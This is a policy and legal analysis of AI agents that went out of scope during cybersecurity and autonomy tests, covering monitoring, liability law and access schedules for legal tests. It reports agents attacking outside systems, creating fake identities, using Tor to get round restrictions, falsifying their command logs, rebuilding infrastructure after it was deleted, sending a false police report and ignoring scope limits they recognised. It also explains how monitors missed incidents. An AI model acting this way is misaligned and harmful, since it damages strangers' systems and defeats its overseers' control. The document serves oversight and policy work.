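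Checks also go out of date. A fictional company's web address may be unused when testers write an exercise but belong to somebody a month later, so Irregular plans to check names again before each run. Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests, which leaves little time to inspect them carefully. Even after the July incident, AISI missed the mistake in its Zero Energy router settings that Help Net Security reported.

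Testers should also confirm that an agent can complete the task by a permitted route. The AISI, OpenAI and Trajectory Labs cases involved tasks that were impossible or appeared to be, and two of Anthropic's incidents began after agents had trouble reaching their intended targets. These cases suggest a link between impossible tasks and agents going out of scope, but they don't show how often agents with such tasks stay within scope. Because checks will miss some broken tasks, an agent should also have a working way to stop and report that it cannot continue, which Opus 4.6 apparently lacked in January.

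### Stating limits in the prompt

Anthropic recommends that testers state in every prompt which targets, actions and networks are in scope, and phrase the limits as instructions. If somebody has left a connection open, the instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies, but the statement "You do not have internet access" is false and may lead the agent to conclude that whatever it can reach must be simulated.

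Clear limits can greatly reduce out-of-scope attacks, as they did in AISI's simulated test of GPT-6 Astra. But a limit stated once may lose its effect over a long run. Anthropic replayed moments shortly before Mythos 5 took harmful actions and added a reminder of the exercise's scope. The model never stopped without a reminder, but it stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action and in 40% when three of its own turns came in between.

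An agent may also understand the limit and ignore it. METR found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. Stating the scope takes almost no effort and is worth doing in every test, but it can't replace a secure sandbox.

### Live monitoring and authority to stop

Martin told Scientific American that the common failure was a lack of monitoring, and the delays in detecting the incidents support him. AISI's agents began acting out of scope on 25 July, and its security team noticed unusual traffic three days later. OpenAI took a week, and Anthropic took about three months to discover its April incident and about seven months to discover its January one.

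OpenAI now aims to alert its safety teams within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour by its most capable unreleased models, according to Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). That would be a great improvement, but the Mythos 5 package was online for only about an hour, so an alert after 30 minutes could have come too late for some of the systems that ran it. Anthropic has built a monitor that can block an action before it runs, end the task and alert a person. In tests on the earlier incidents, Anthropic's live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A separate monitor that reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the claim in that reasoning that everything was simulated.

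A monitor should not rely only on an agent's own account of its actions. METR found that agents had falsified the record of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated in the OpenAI case, though only on a small scale. Records of network traffic made outside the sandbox are harder for an agent to alter.

Irregular argues that monitoring cybersecurity exercises is unusually hard because permitted attacks look much like forbidden ones. If one run in 10,000 goes out of scope, a monitor that catches it but also flags 1% of harmless runs would raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. One critic quoted by The Record called Irregular's account "full of excuses", and the publication noted that the company said manual review was insufficient but promised much more of it.

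If the monitor ended every flagged run, the testers would lose about 1% of their runs to false alarms, which is a small loss compared with the harm of a break-in. They would have to report the lost runs, because the most capable agents might trigger more alarms and so score lower. In a test without internet access, the monitor can also use a much simpler rule and end the run on any contact with an address outside the range, whether or not it looks like an attack. That rule would not work for a test with open access, which is another reason to grant such access sparingly.

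Somebody also needs the authority to act on an alarm. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of its alert. Anthropic's affected runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, too long for one person to watch, so the software should be able to end a run by itself. A person should then have to approve any restart, because a tester with a deadline has a reason to let a doubtful run continue. Closing the route an agent used may not be enough. After OpenAI deleted its agents' message board and revoked their credentials, the agents rebuilt the board another way.

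### Realism and AISI's change of mind

Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg that testers need to get models "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario", according to Claims Journal. Real attackers use the internet, so a sealed test may underestimate what a model could do for them. AISI allowed internet access for the same reason. It now says the risk had seemed acceptable with earlier models, and that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable.

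AISI still aims for realistic tests and is building finer network controls that should preserve what each exercise needs. Irregular also favours controlled access, although it sells these tests and has an interest in making them as realistic as possible. Their remaining disagreement is probably about how often a test needs the real internet.

The July runs are a poor argument for open access, because AISI could probably have supplied the tools without it. The argument is stronger when a test measures how an agent deals with real companies, since a simulation may omit the checks that would stop the agent. Even then, the people at risk are often strangers who never agreed to take part, and the tester may be legally liable for harm to them. Testers could use simulated services for the hundreds of repeated runs that a precise score requires, and keep real access for a few closely watched runs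 in which a person or a monitor can block each action before it affects anyone outside the test.

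## Legal exposure from tests with real-world access

US and UK computer-crime laws have no general exception for research. If an agent enters a stranger's system during a test, the people who ran the test may face prosecution, lawsuits or regulatory action. Their liability depends largely on what they knew and intended, and the main statutes on that point were written decades before AI agents existed.

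### Network access and computer-crime law

The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which covers almost any computer connected to the internet. Its basic offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or beyond the authorisation given, and obtaining information from it. Other offences cover damage to computers or data. Victims can also sue, usually if they can show at least $5,000 of losses within a year.

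Only whoever controls a computer can authorise access to it, so a developer that lets an evaluator test its model cannot authorise the model to enter anyone else's system. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they misuse information they were allowed to see. Reading a public web page is therefore unlikely to be an offence, but using a stolen password to enter a private database is clearly unauthorised access.

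Intent is much harder to establish. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's advisory, describes three situations. If a user tells an agent to break into a system, the agent is the user's instrument. If the user gives a capable agent a broad goal, the dispute is over whether the break-in was foreseeable enough for the user to have acted knowingly. If the agent does something nobody anticipated, criminal intent is difficult to prove. AISI's July runs look most like the broad-goal case, because AISI gave its agents open internet access and no stated limits. Anthropic's look more like the unanticipated case, because its staff believed the exercises had no internet connection.

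A tester who repeated either set-up today would find it harder to claim surprise. Courts can also treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but under the Supreme Court's test, the defendant must have believed that a fact was probably true and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Leaving transcripts unread for months probably doesn't meet that test unless somebody suspected what was in them.

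The CFAA offence of recklessly causing damage applies only to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization". Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) quote this clause in *AI Gone Rogue*. They see recklessness as an easier way to establish liability, and argue that disabling a capable model's safeguards while it has a route to outside networks could be reckless. But recklessness about the damage would not remove the need to prove intentional access.

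They also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program had spread across the early internet. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asks how OpenAI's case differs and why nobody has charged the company. One difference is that Morris designed his program to enter other people's computers and misjudged the damage, whereas OpenAI says it meant its agents to stay inside the sandbox. The precedent is therefore strong against a tester who sends an agent into strangers' machines and underestimates the harm, but weaker if the tester didn't expect the agent to get out.

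A recent appeals court decision helps clarify who "accesses" a computer when an agent does the work. Perplexity, an AI company, offers an agent that shops on Amazon for its users. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, lifted an injunction against Perplexity because it thought Amazon was unlikely to win. The court called the agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes", according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), and found that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, partly because information passed through the user's own device. Ropes & Gray's *In Law360, Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means* (2026) suggests that exposure may depend on whether the user's device or the AI itself contacts the outside server.

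In an autonomy test, the agent usually runs on machines that the evaluator or developer controls, and no customer directs it. The court's reasoning therefore seems to make the tester the person who accesses the system. That reasoning doesn't settle whether the access is intentional when the agent departs from the plan. The case has also gone back to the lower court for further proceedings (*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Eric Goldman's blog, 2026).

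In June 2026, an executive order directed the Justice Department to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally. Cohen and colleagues warn that companies may now face legal exposure that didn't exist a few months earlier. The order makes prosecution more likely but, as Alston & Bird note, it doesn't expand the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

The basic offence in the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to intend to secure access to a program or data and to know that the access is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that this intent appears to be missing in OpenAI's case, and identifies a possible gap in the law for negligent or reckless release of a dangerous system. The Act does have an offence of recklessly impairing a computer, but the offender must still know that the act is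 unauthorised, which a tester who honestly believed that the sandbox was sealed would not.

### Accounts, terms of service and false identities

GitHub confirmed that some of the AISI agents' actions violated its terms of service. The agent that tried to get harmful code into an open-source project had created several fake identities and used the Tor anonymity network to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. AISI and GitHub removed what the agent had left behind and notified the users it had dealt with.

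Breaking the terms of a company's website is usually a contract matter. The company can close the account or sue for its losses, but federal prosecutors have had instructions since 2022 not to bring CFAA charges over an ordinary breach of terms. Continuing to use the site after the company has withdrawn permission is riskier. In 2016, the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable under the CFAA for accessing Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. An agent that evades a block could put its tester in a similar position, although the tester might not know about the block.

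Terms may also be binding even if only the agent clicked "I agree". Most US states have adopted a law under which automated programs can form a contract even if no person reviews it. Courts have not settled how that law applies to an account nobody asked the agent to open.

Using an invented name online is not generally a crime. Fraud usually requires dishonesty intended to gain money or property or to make someone else lose it. Forged identity documents are more serious because using them to deceive a bank is an offence in both countries. Attempting RepliBench's identity check was lawful because the service was simulated. A tester who told an agent to send forged documents to a real bank would be planning the deception, so the agent's autonomy would offer little defence.

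US law requires banks to collect an individual customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and then verify the person's identity. UK banks have similar duties under money-laundering regulations. A tester who opens an account and conceals that an agent will run it may be misleading the bank about how the account will be used.

Cloud providers have no general duty to verify their customers' identities. The US Commerce Department proposed one in January 2024, but only for foreign customers. Providers still have to comply with sanctions, and they check payment details to avoid fraud and unpaid bills. Whether an agent can sign up for a cloud account therefore depends partly on each provider's own policy, which the provider can tighten at any time.

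### Contact with people and personal data

No general US or UK law requires a person's consent before an AI agent contacts them. US rules on human research require informed consent, or an ethics board's permission to proceed without it, but they mainly cover research that federal agencies conduct or fund. California bans using undisclosed bots to deceive people in order to sell them something or influence their vote. That ban probably wouldn't cover an agent trying to get its code approved.

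Deceiving an official carries greater legal risk. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model sent a false murder report to police in Philadelphia in July. A person who knowingly did that could face charges, but if nobody planned the report, prosecutors would again have to show that a human had the required knowledge.

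UK and EU data-protection law depends less on intent. AISI's agent researched the project's maintainers before approaching them, and collecting information about identifiable people counts as processing personal data. The organisation that decides why and how to process the data needs a lawful basis, must collect no more than necessary and normally has to inform the people concerned. An evaluator might argue that it never decided to research the maintainers, but a regulator could reply that the evaluator chose the task, the agent and the open connection.

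The UK also makes it an offence to obtain personal data "knowingly or recklessly" without the consent of the organisation that controls it. This may partly fill the gap that Mishcon de Reya identify. If an agent copied a customer database, a reckless tester might be guilty of this offence even if they lacked the knowledge that the Computer Misuse Act requires. The penalty is only a fine, and the offence's application to agents is untested.

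### One break-in and three possible defendants

Suppose an evaluator rents a cloud server and gives a developer's model open internet access. Nobody tells the model to attack outsiders, but it exploits a flaw in a small company's website and copies its customer records. The company spends $500,000 on investigation, repairs and notifying customers.

| Possible defendant | Basis for a claim | Main obstacle |
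|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | It gave the agent open access without adequate limits or monitoring | The CFAA requires intentional access, and negligence law restricts claims for purely financial loss |
| Developer | It supplied a model that it knew might attack outsiders, perhaps with filters switched off | The evaluator controlled the connection |
| Cloud provider | It ignored warnings about the attack | It usually has no duty to monitor everything a customer does |

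Negligence is the most likely civil claim, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026). The company suing would have to show that a defendant failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Each published incident makes this easier to show. But many US and English courts don't allow negligence claims for financial loss alone. The company would probably argue that altered files or disabled machines count as property damage, and courts have disagreed about when they do.

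A recent California law bars the developer from defending itself solely by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The developer could still argue that the evaluator caused the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. The CFAA's civil provision also excludes claims for negligently designed software, which would help a developer whose only fault was in how it built the model.

The cloud provider has the least legal exposure of the three. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents also compromised the account of a customer of the cloud company Modal. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that Modal said its platform and isolation controls had not been compromised. The claim would be much stronger against a different kind of supplier that had built the exercise and left the connection open by mistake.

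### Dividing the loss by contract

Suppose a court finds all three at fault and assigns 60% of the $500,000 loss to the evaluator, 30% to the developer and 10% to the cloud provider. Their shares are $300,000, $150,000 and $50,000. If the evaluator has only $100,000, local law determines who bears the remaining $200,000 of its share. The small company bears it if each defendant owes only its own share, but the developer or cloud provider has to cover it if the company can collect the full amount from any defendant.

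If the developer had agreed in advance to cover the evaluator's liability, it would bear $450,000 of the loss. Such a promise protects a small evaluator and makes the victim more likely to receive payment, but the victim can still sue either of them. Courts may refuse to enforce a promise to cover deliberate wrongdoing. Insurance is another option, though the law firm Vorys advises companies to check their cyber, professional liability and directors' policies for gaps.

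The contract should also state who configures the network, who tests it, who monitors the runs and who can stop them. If the contract is vague about this, an accident is more likely and the later dispute is harder to resolve. Lowenstein Sandler recommends that contracts with model providers, evaluators and sandbox companies require notice of incidents, including to parties outside the testing arrangement. In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the party that caused the incident held the main evidence, and a victim that doesn't know about a break-in can't warn its customers or bring a claim.

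Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards, because a documented risk analysis can help defend against a charge of recklessness. The same document could hurt a tester who identified a serious risk and went ahead without addressing it. This gives testers a reason to act on the analysis rather than avoid writing one, since without a record they would have little evidence of care.

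### What authorities have done since July 2026

| Authority | Action | Does it concern testing? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Demanded documents and testimony | Partly |
| Senator Josh Hawley | Opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach | Yes |
| 15 state attorneys general | Told OpenAI to preserve evidence | Yes |
| California's attorney general | Sued OpenAI | Yes |
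| At least eight states | Sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users | No |
| Arizona's attorney general | Opened a criminal investigation into AI agents in banks | No stated link |

The FTC, which enforces laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, took early steps in its inquiry before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so that test did not prompt it, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that the October demands to OpenAI and Anthropic each ran to more than 50 pages and covered marketing and privacy policies as well as security incidents and safeguards. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and had announced no enforcement action by 4 November, as Infobae reported.

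Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over 'rogue' AI agents* reports that an FTC official told Reuters the agency would also seek information and testimony from METR, an outside evaluator. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, rejects the idea that agents "break loose" and has said that logs showed them following instructions. His view fits the Ninth Circuit's description of an agent as a tool, but fits less well with METR's finding that OpenAI's agents joined the attack while recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

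The state attorneys general sent their letter in early August, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI tested its models. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its tests. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

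California can pursue these claims without proving that OpenAI intended its agents to enter Hugging Face, which avoids the main difficulty with the CFAA. If California wins, developers could be liable for their public statements about their sandboxes and monitoring whenever a test goes wrong. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

According to California's complaint, OpenAI reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a tiny sum for OpenAI, but a different way of counting could produce a much larger figure. The state also wants OpenAI to give up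 any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it tests models, and these demands would probably matter more than the penalties.

The eight states' lawsuits allege harm to children and other users, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Arizona is investigating the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents", but NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents* reports no connection to a test.

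In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (July 2026), Arnold and Llerena argued that the Hugging Face attack showed a need for stronger information-sharing requirements. In October, a federal task force that Ferguson co-chairs announced that AI companies must report and fix incidents immediately, according to Curi. In the UK, AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities on its own incident, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*.

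### Safe harbours for AI safety research

A legal safe harbour protects people from certain claims or charges if they meet set conditions. Shayne Longpre and colleagues, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), proposed that AI developers promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their systems in good faith and follow rules for disclosing flaws. Such a promise would help an independent researcher whose test breaks a developer's terms of service, but it would not prevent legal action by a company that the agent attacked, because a developer can waive only its own rights.

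The US Justice Department's 2022 policy directs federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must aim to test or fix a security flaw and work in a way designed to avoid harm. An autonomy test may not qualify, because its purpose is to measure the agent rather than the security of the website it enters. The policy also doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop victims from suing. In the UK, the CyberUp Campaign, a coalition that includes security companies, wants the Computer Misuse Act to include a defence for security work in the public interest. That defence would protect researchers from conviction, but they could still have to pay compensation.

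None of these arrangements covers damage to outsiders. The case for extending them is that the public benefits from knowing what a dangerous model can do, while the evaluator bears the legal risk. One lawsuit could ruin a small non-profit, so evaluators of that kind may avoid tests that need real access or leave them to developers, which have a stake in the results. Uncertainty about criminal liability could also discourage evaluators from disclosing incidents promptly.

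However, immunity would make strangers pay for accidents in research they didn't agree to and can't control. The tester chooses what access to allow and can add a monitor or use a simulated service, but has less reason to do either if somebody else bears the cost of an accident. Requiring "reasonable precautions" as a condition of immunity would help, but a victim with a $500,000 bill would still have to pay it if the tester had been careful.

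Separating punishment from compensation makes more sense. A law could protect testers from prosecution if they limited access, monitored every run and reported incidents quickly, but still require them to pay for the damage. Using the earlier figures, if one run in 10,000 caused a $500,000 loss, damage would average $50 per run, or $250,000 for 5,000 runs. An evaluation programme with a budget of several million dollars could probably afford that. Insurers would charge more than this average because the true rate is uncertain and one run can harm many companies at once. Developers could pay into a shared compensation fund for evaluators that can't buy insurance.

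## Specifying access in a legal autonomy test

A law could also restrict AI systems that score above a set level on an autonomy test, before any harm occurs. The law would have to specify what access a system has during the test, because otherwise whoever sets up the test could largely decide the result.

Suppose a rule restricts any system that completes a hosting task in at least 25% of runs. The hypothetical agent described earlier had to open an account, rent a server and deploy software on it. When given a network connection but no account, it succeeded in 8% of runs, so the rule would not restrict it. A developer who wanted to be surer of avoiding the restriction could remove the connection and truthfully report 0%. An allow-list that leaves out sign-up pages would have the same effect and be harder to notice.

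An evaluator can also raise the score by doing some of the steps for the agent. Supplying the account raises the same agent's score to 40%, and supplying a rented server raises it to 50%. A much weaker model that can never open an account or rent anything would exceed the threshold if it could deploy software on a ready server in 30% of runs. The rule would then restrict that model for being autonomous, although a person had opened the account and rented the server.

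### What current instruments require

The EU code and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois mostly leave developers to define dangerous capabilities and choose how to test for them. None of them sets a fixed autonomy score above which a system faces restrictions.

The EU code has the most specific wording on access. Appendix 3.2, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires developers to test a model under conditions that fit how they expect people to use it, for example with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". Expected uses include products the developer has "planned or considered", so a company preparing to sell a web-browsing agent can't properly test the model without a browser. Evaluations must also match what relevant attackers could get the model to do.

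The code doesn't define "equivalent", so it's unclear whether a stored copy of the web is equivalent to the live one, and whether the agent or the tester should supply an account, money or an identity. Developers must report "the access and other resources provided to" their evaluation teams, but this refers to what the human evaluators receive, such as computing budgets and access to the model's reasoning. Developers must also describe how they ran each evaluation. A careful description would cover the agent's access, but the code doesn't list that separately.

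Published reports include some test conditions. For example, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes flexible limits on text processing in cybersecurity tests. Those details help readers interpret a score, but they don't show whether the agent could reach a real website.

California requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. The items Goodwin lists do not include what access an agent had during those assessments.

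Illinois requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed law, requires the framework to cover "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer", so the developer chooses both the threshold and the test. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks carried out with "no meaningful human oversight", but its rules on frameworks and incident reports don't specify tools or test environments.

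New York's amended RAISE Act probably leaves the same gap. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of both that act and California's law.

A developer could fill the gap by including an access schedule in its own framework. The Illinois bill prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks, so the state could act if a developer falsely claimed to have followed the schedule. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). But the bill does not require developers to publish such a schedule.

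### METR's Task Standard

METR's Task Standard is a common format for agent tasks that records much of the agent's access in a machine-readable file. *Bounty*, METR's call for new tasks, gives "no internet, HTTP-get only, full internet" as examples of network access. If the file lists no network permission, the agent gets no internet. The file can also list the credentials a task needs.

For tasks that need an extra machine, METR provides fields for specifying its processors, memory, graphics processors and operating system. If a file needed to build the machine is missing, the setup must fail. A legal test should have a similar rule, so that a run with a missing item doesn't count as the agent's failure.

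An accurate record of a task's permissions can still show more access than the task needs. METR's *Implementation*, a guide for task writers, gives the example of a task with a graphics processor on a second machine. The two machines communicate over the internet, so the task must be given the "full_internet" permission, even if the agent only has to reach one address.

A task file also doesn't describe all the access an agent has. The agent has at least a command line or Python, but its scaffold may add other tools. The file's fields for extra machines don't cover money, identity or human contact. According to METR's *Resources*, the organization tries to avoid tasks whose results depend heavily on tools, which makes sense for measuring engineering skill. An autonomy law would need to require a record of those dependencies, because they can determine whether a system exceeds the threshold.

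Published lists of agent features could supply more headings. The EU code's list of risk sources includes access to tools, other AI systems, computing power and physical systems. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* classifies benchmarks by the agent's "capability envelope" and, separately, by how realistic the environment is. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 agent systems by features including tools, memory, privileged execution and third-party extensions. All 16 have tools and privileged execution, so a text-only test would be a poor match for any of them. Neither the EU list nor the comparison in *Clawed and Dangerous* has a heading for money or identity, so a legal schedule would have to add both.

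### A sample schedule

Suppose the task is to obtain a rented machine and get a language model working on it. The schedules below describe a closed test and a more open one. "Withheld" means the tester does not supply the item, but the agent may be able to obtain it.

**Closed test**

| Item | Access | Limit | Ability left untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Real | Shell and administrator rights on one virtual machine | Using desktop software |
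| Network | Simulated | Stored web pages and software packages | Coping with live websites and bot checks |
| Credentials | Simulated | Ready account with an imitation cloud provider | Opening an account |
| Computing power | Real | Two graphics processors owned by the tester | Expanding beyond two |
| Money | Simulated | $200 balance | Earning money or making a real payment |
| Identity | Withheld | No identity documents or company details | Passing an identity check |
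| Human contact | Simulated | A language model plays support staff | Persuading real people |

**More open test**

| Item | Access | Limit | Ability left untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Real | Shell, administrator rights and a browser | Little on this task |
| Network | Real | Open internet, but a reviewer can block actions that affect outsiders | Acting without a reviewer |
| Credentials | Withheld | The agent must open its own cloud account | Recovering from a cancelled account |
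| Computing power | Real | Two rented graphics processors, capped by the provider | Expanding beyond two |
| Money | Real | Prepaid card with $200 | Earning money |
| Identity | Real | The tester's company details, email address and phone number, with a notice that an AI operates the account | Passing checks without a sponsor |
| Human contact | Real | Provider's staff who have agreed to take part | Dealing with people who don't expect a test |

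Suppose one model attempts both tests. It rents machines equally well in each, but installs the language model more often in the open test because it can consult live documentation.

| Step (invented figures) | Closed test | More open test |
|---|---|---|
| Open a cloud account | Supplied | 30% |
| Rent and set up a machine | 80% | 80% |
| Install a working model | 50% | 75% |
| Complete the whole task | 40% | 18% |

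If the steps are independent, a 25% threshold restricts this model under the closed test but not under the more open one. The model scores lower on the more open test because the agent has to open a real account. Supplying that account would raise its score on that test from 18% to 60%, so "open" and "closed" are poor descriptions of how hard a test is.

The law also has to state the number of runs. Nine successes in 50 runs would give a score of 18%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 31%, which includes the 25% threshold. At the same observed rate, testers would need around 150 runs to exclude the threshold from the interval.

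The law could block the simplest manipulations with two rules. The first would forbid testers to supply anything the agent is supposed to obtain for itself, which would make the closed test invalid as a measure of whether an agent can get its own account. The second would forbid them to withhold access that the product has or that the developer plans to add, so a developer could not test a web-browsing product without a browser. For items that the tester simulates, the law could require evidence that agents do about as well with the real service.

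### When new access should trigger a retest

The EU code requires developers to update their risk reports when they have reason to believe that their case for a model's safety no longer holds. Such reasons include material changes through "access to additional tools", new uses of the model and new integrations. If the update results from a deliberate change to a model, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. The code's glossary defines versions with access to different tools as versions of the same model, so adding a tool can probably count as a deliberate change to that model.

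The American wording is less helpful. A shopping assistant that gains a payment card may have the same model weights as before, so it's unclear whether the model is "substantially modified". The Illinois bill makes developers explain how they decide this, which again lets them choose what counts. If a developer put an access schedule in its Californian safety framework, it would have to publish and justify any "material modification" within 30 days, but DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law doesn't define that term.

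An access schedule would make it clearer when a developer has to retest: when the product gains an item that the test withheld, a simulated item becomes real or a limit rises. In the example, connecting the product to a ready cloud account could raise its success rate from 18% to 60% without any change to the model. The product's access should be compared with the access in the last test, not the previous release. Otherwise a developer could add ten tools one at a time and argue that no single addition was material.

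Retesting after every new plug-in would be impractical, and developers may not know what tools their customers connect. Testers could instead assess each kind of access once, such as the ability to make payments up to a set limit. A new payment tool within that limit would then need only a quick check. The EU code allows lighter tests at chosen trigger points, and an example safety framework from METR (2025) has triggers for both lighter and full evaluations. A full retest would make sense when a quick check shows a clear rise in the score or when the previous score was close to the threshold.

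### Uniform schedule or evaluator discretion

A uniform schedule lets developers predict how a test will run and makes it harder for evaluators to favour one company. Some evidence suggests that the choice of test affects which models look safest. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis* compared how four safety benchmarks ranked 12 models and found almost no agreement (a score of 0.10, where 1 means identical rankings). Some disagreement was to be expected because the benchmarks covered different risks, and four is a small number. Even so, an evaluator free to choose the benchmark could probably change which company's model came out best.

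The argument for giving evaluators discretion is that a fixed schedule becomes outdated and lets developers prepare for the test. They could train a model to do badly on the listed tasks, or design a product that stays just inside the listed limits. An evaluator with discretion can follow up on unexpected behaviour, which is why the EU code requires some open-ended testing.

A uniform access schedule should determine whether the legal restriction applies, because developers need to know what rule they have to meet. Evaluators should be free to run other tests and publish them separately, listing every step they supplied. A worrying result could lead to an official retest or a change to the schedule. However, a model that is dangerous with access the schedule doesn't cover could remain unrestricted while officials revise the schedule. The chairs who drafted the EU code's safety chapter recommended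 regular reviews, for instance every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Two years is probably too long for an access schedule, but a regulator could use the same kind of emergency power.

### Who checks the configuration

A schedule records the access testers intended to give, which may differ from the access the agent had. For example, Anthropic's prompts described a sealed environment while the internet connection was open. Somebody therefore has to inspect the running system as well as the documents.

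The Illinois law requires an annual independent audit starting in 2028. Under the engrossed bill, the auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" to check compliance. But an auditor who comes once a year may miss a network route that was open for one night several months earlier, unless somebody kept the traffic records.

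*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually at its offices. The paper focuses on how developers use AI internally, not on legal autonomy tests, but one of its priorities is checking the permissions of internal agents and whether the agents can get around them, which requires much of the same work. Before a test, an embedded assessor could try the network routes from inside the sandbox, inspect the cloud account's permissions and confirm the card's limit. Afterwards, the assessor could compare the schedule with the provider's records.

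Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and targeted investigations after serious incidents or material changes. Giving a product new access could count as a material change, so the same assessor could check whether the developer had retested the product. Charnock and colleagues would also require developers to give a specific reason for refusing an information request.

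Two pilots suggest that the approach can work, though both were small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In the later six-day investigation at OpenAI, the outside researchers could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Without that data, an assessor could not independently confirm which network routes had been open, so working in the developer's building does not guarantee the necessary access. The chief executives of both companies have since committed to hosting embedded assessments, but if a restriction depended on assessors having access, the law would have to require developers to provide it.

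Embedded assessors may see trade secrets, and helping them takes up staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising them, limiting what they can take off site and agreeing standard terms in advance. Independence may be harder to protect, because an assessor who works beside the same team for months may come to trust it too much. A regulator could reduce this risk by choosing and rotating the assessors, and by barring them from checking tests their own organisations designed.

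If the actual access differs from the schedule, the assessor should report the difference to the regulator immediately, because the regulator may be about to clear or restrict a system based on an invalid score. Charnock and colleagues would send serious or unresolved concerns to the developer's board or another oversight body, and to government if those channels failed. That may suit many internal safety problems, but it is too slow for a legal test.
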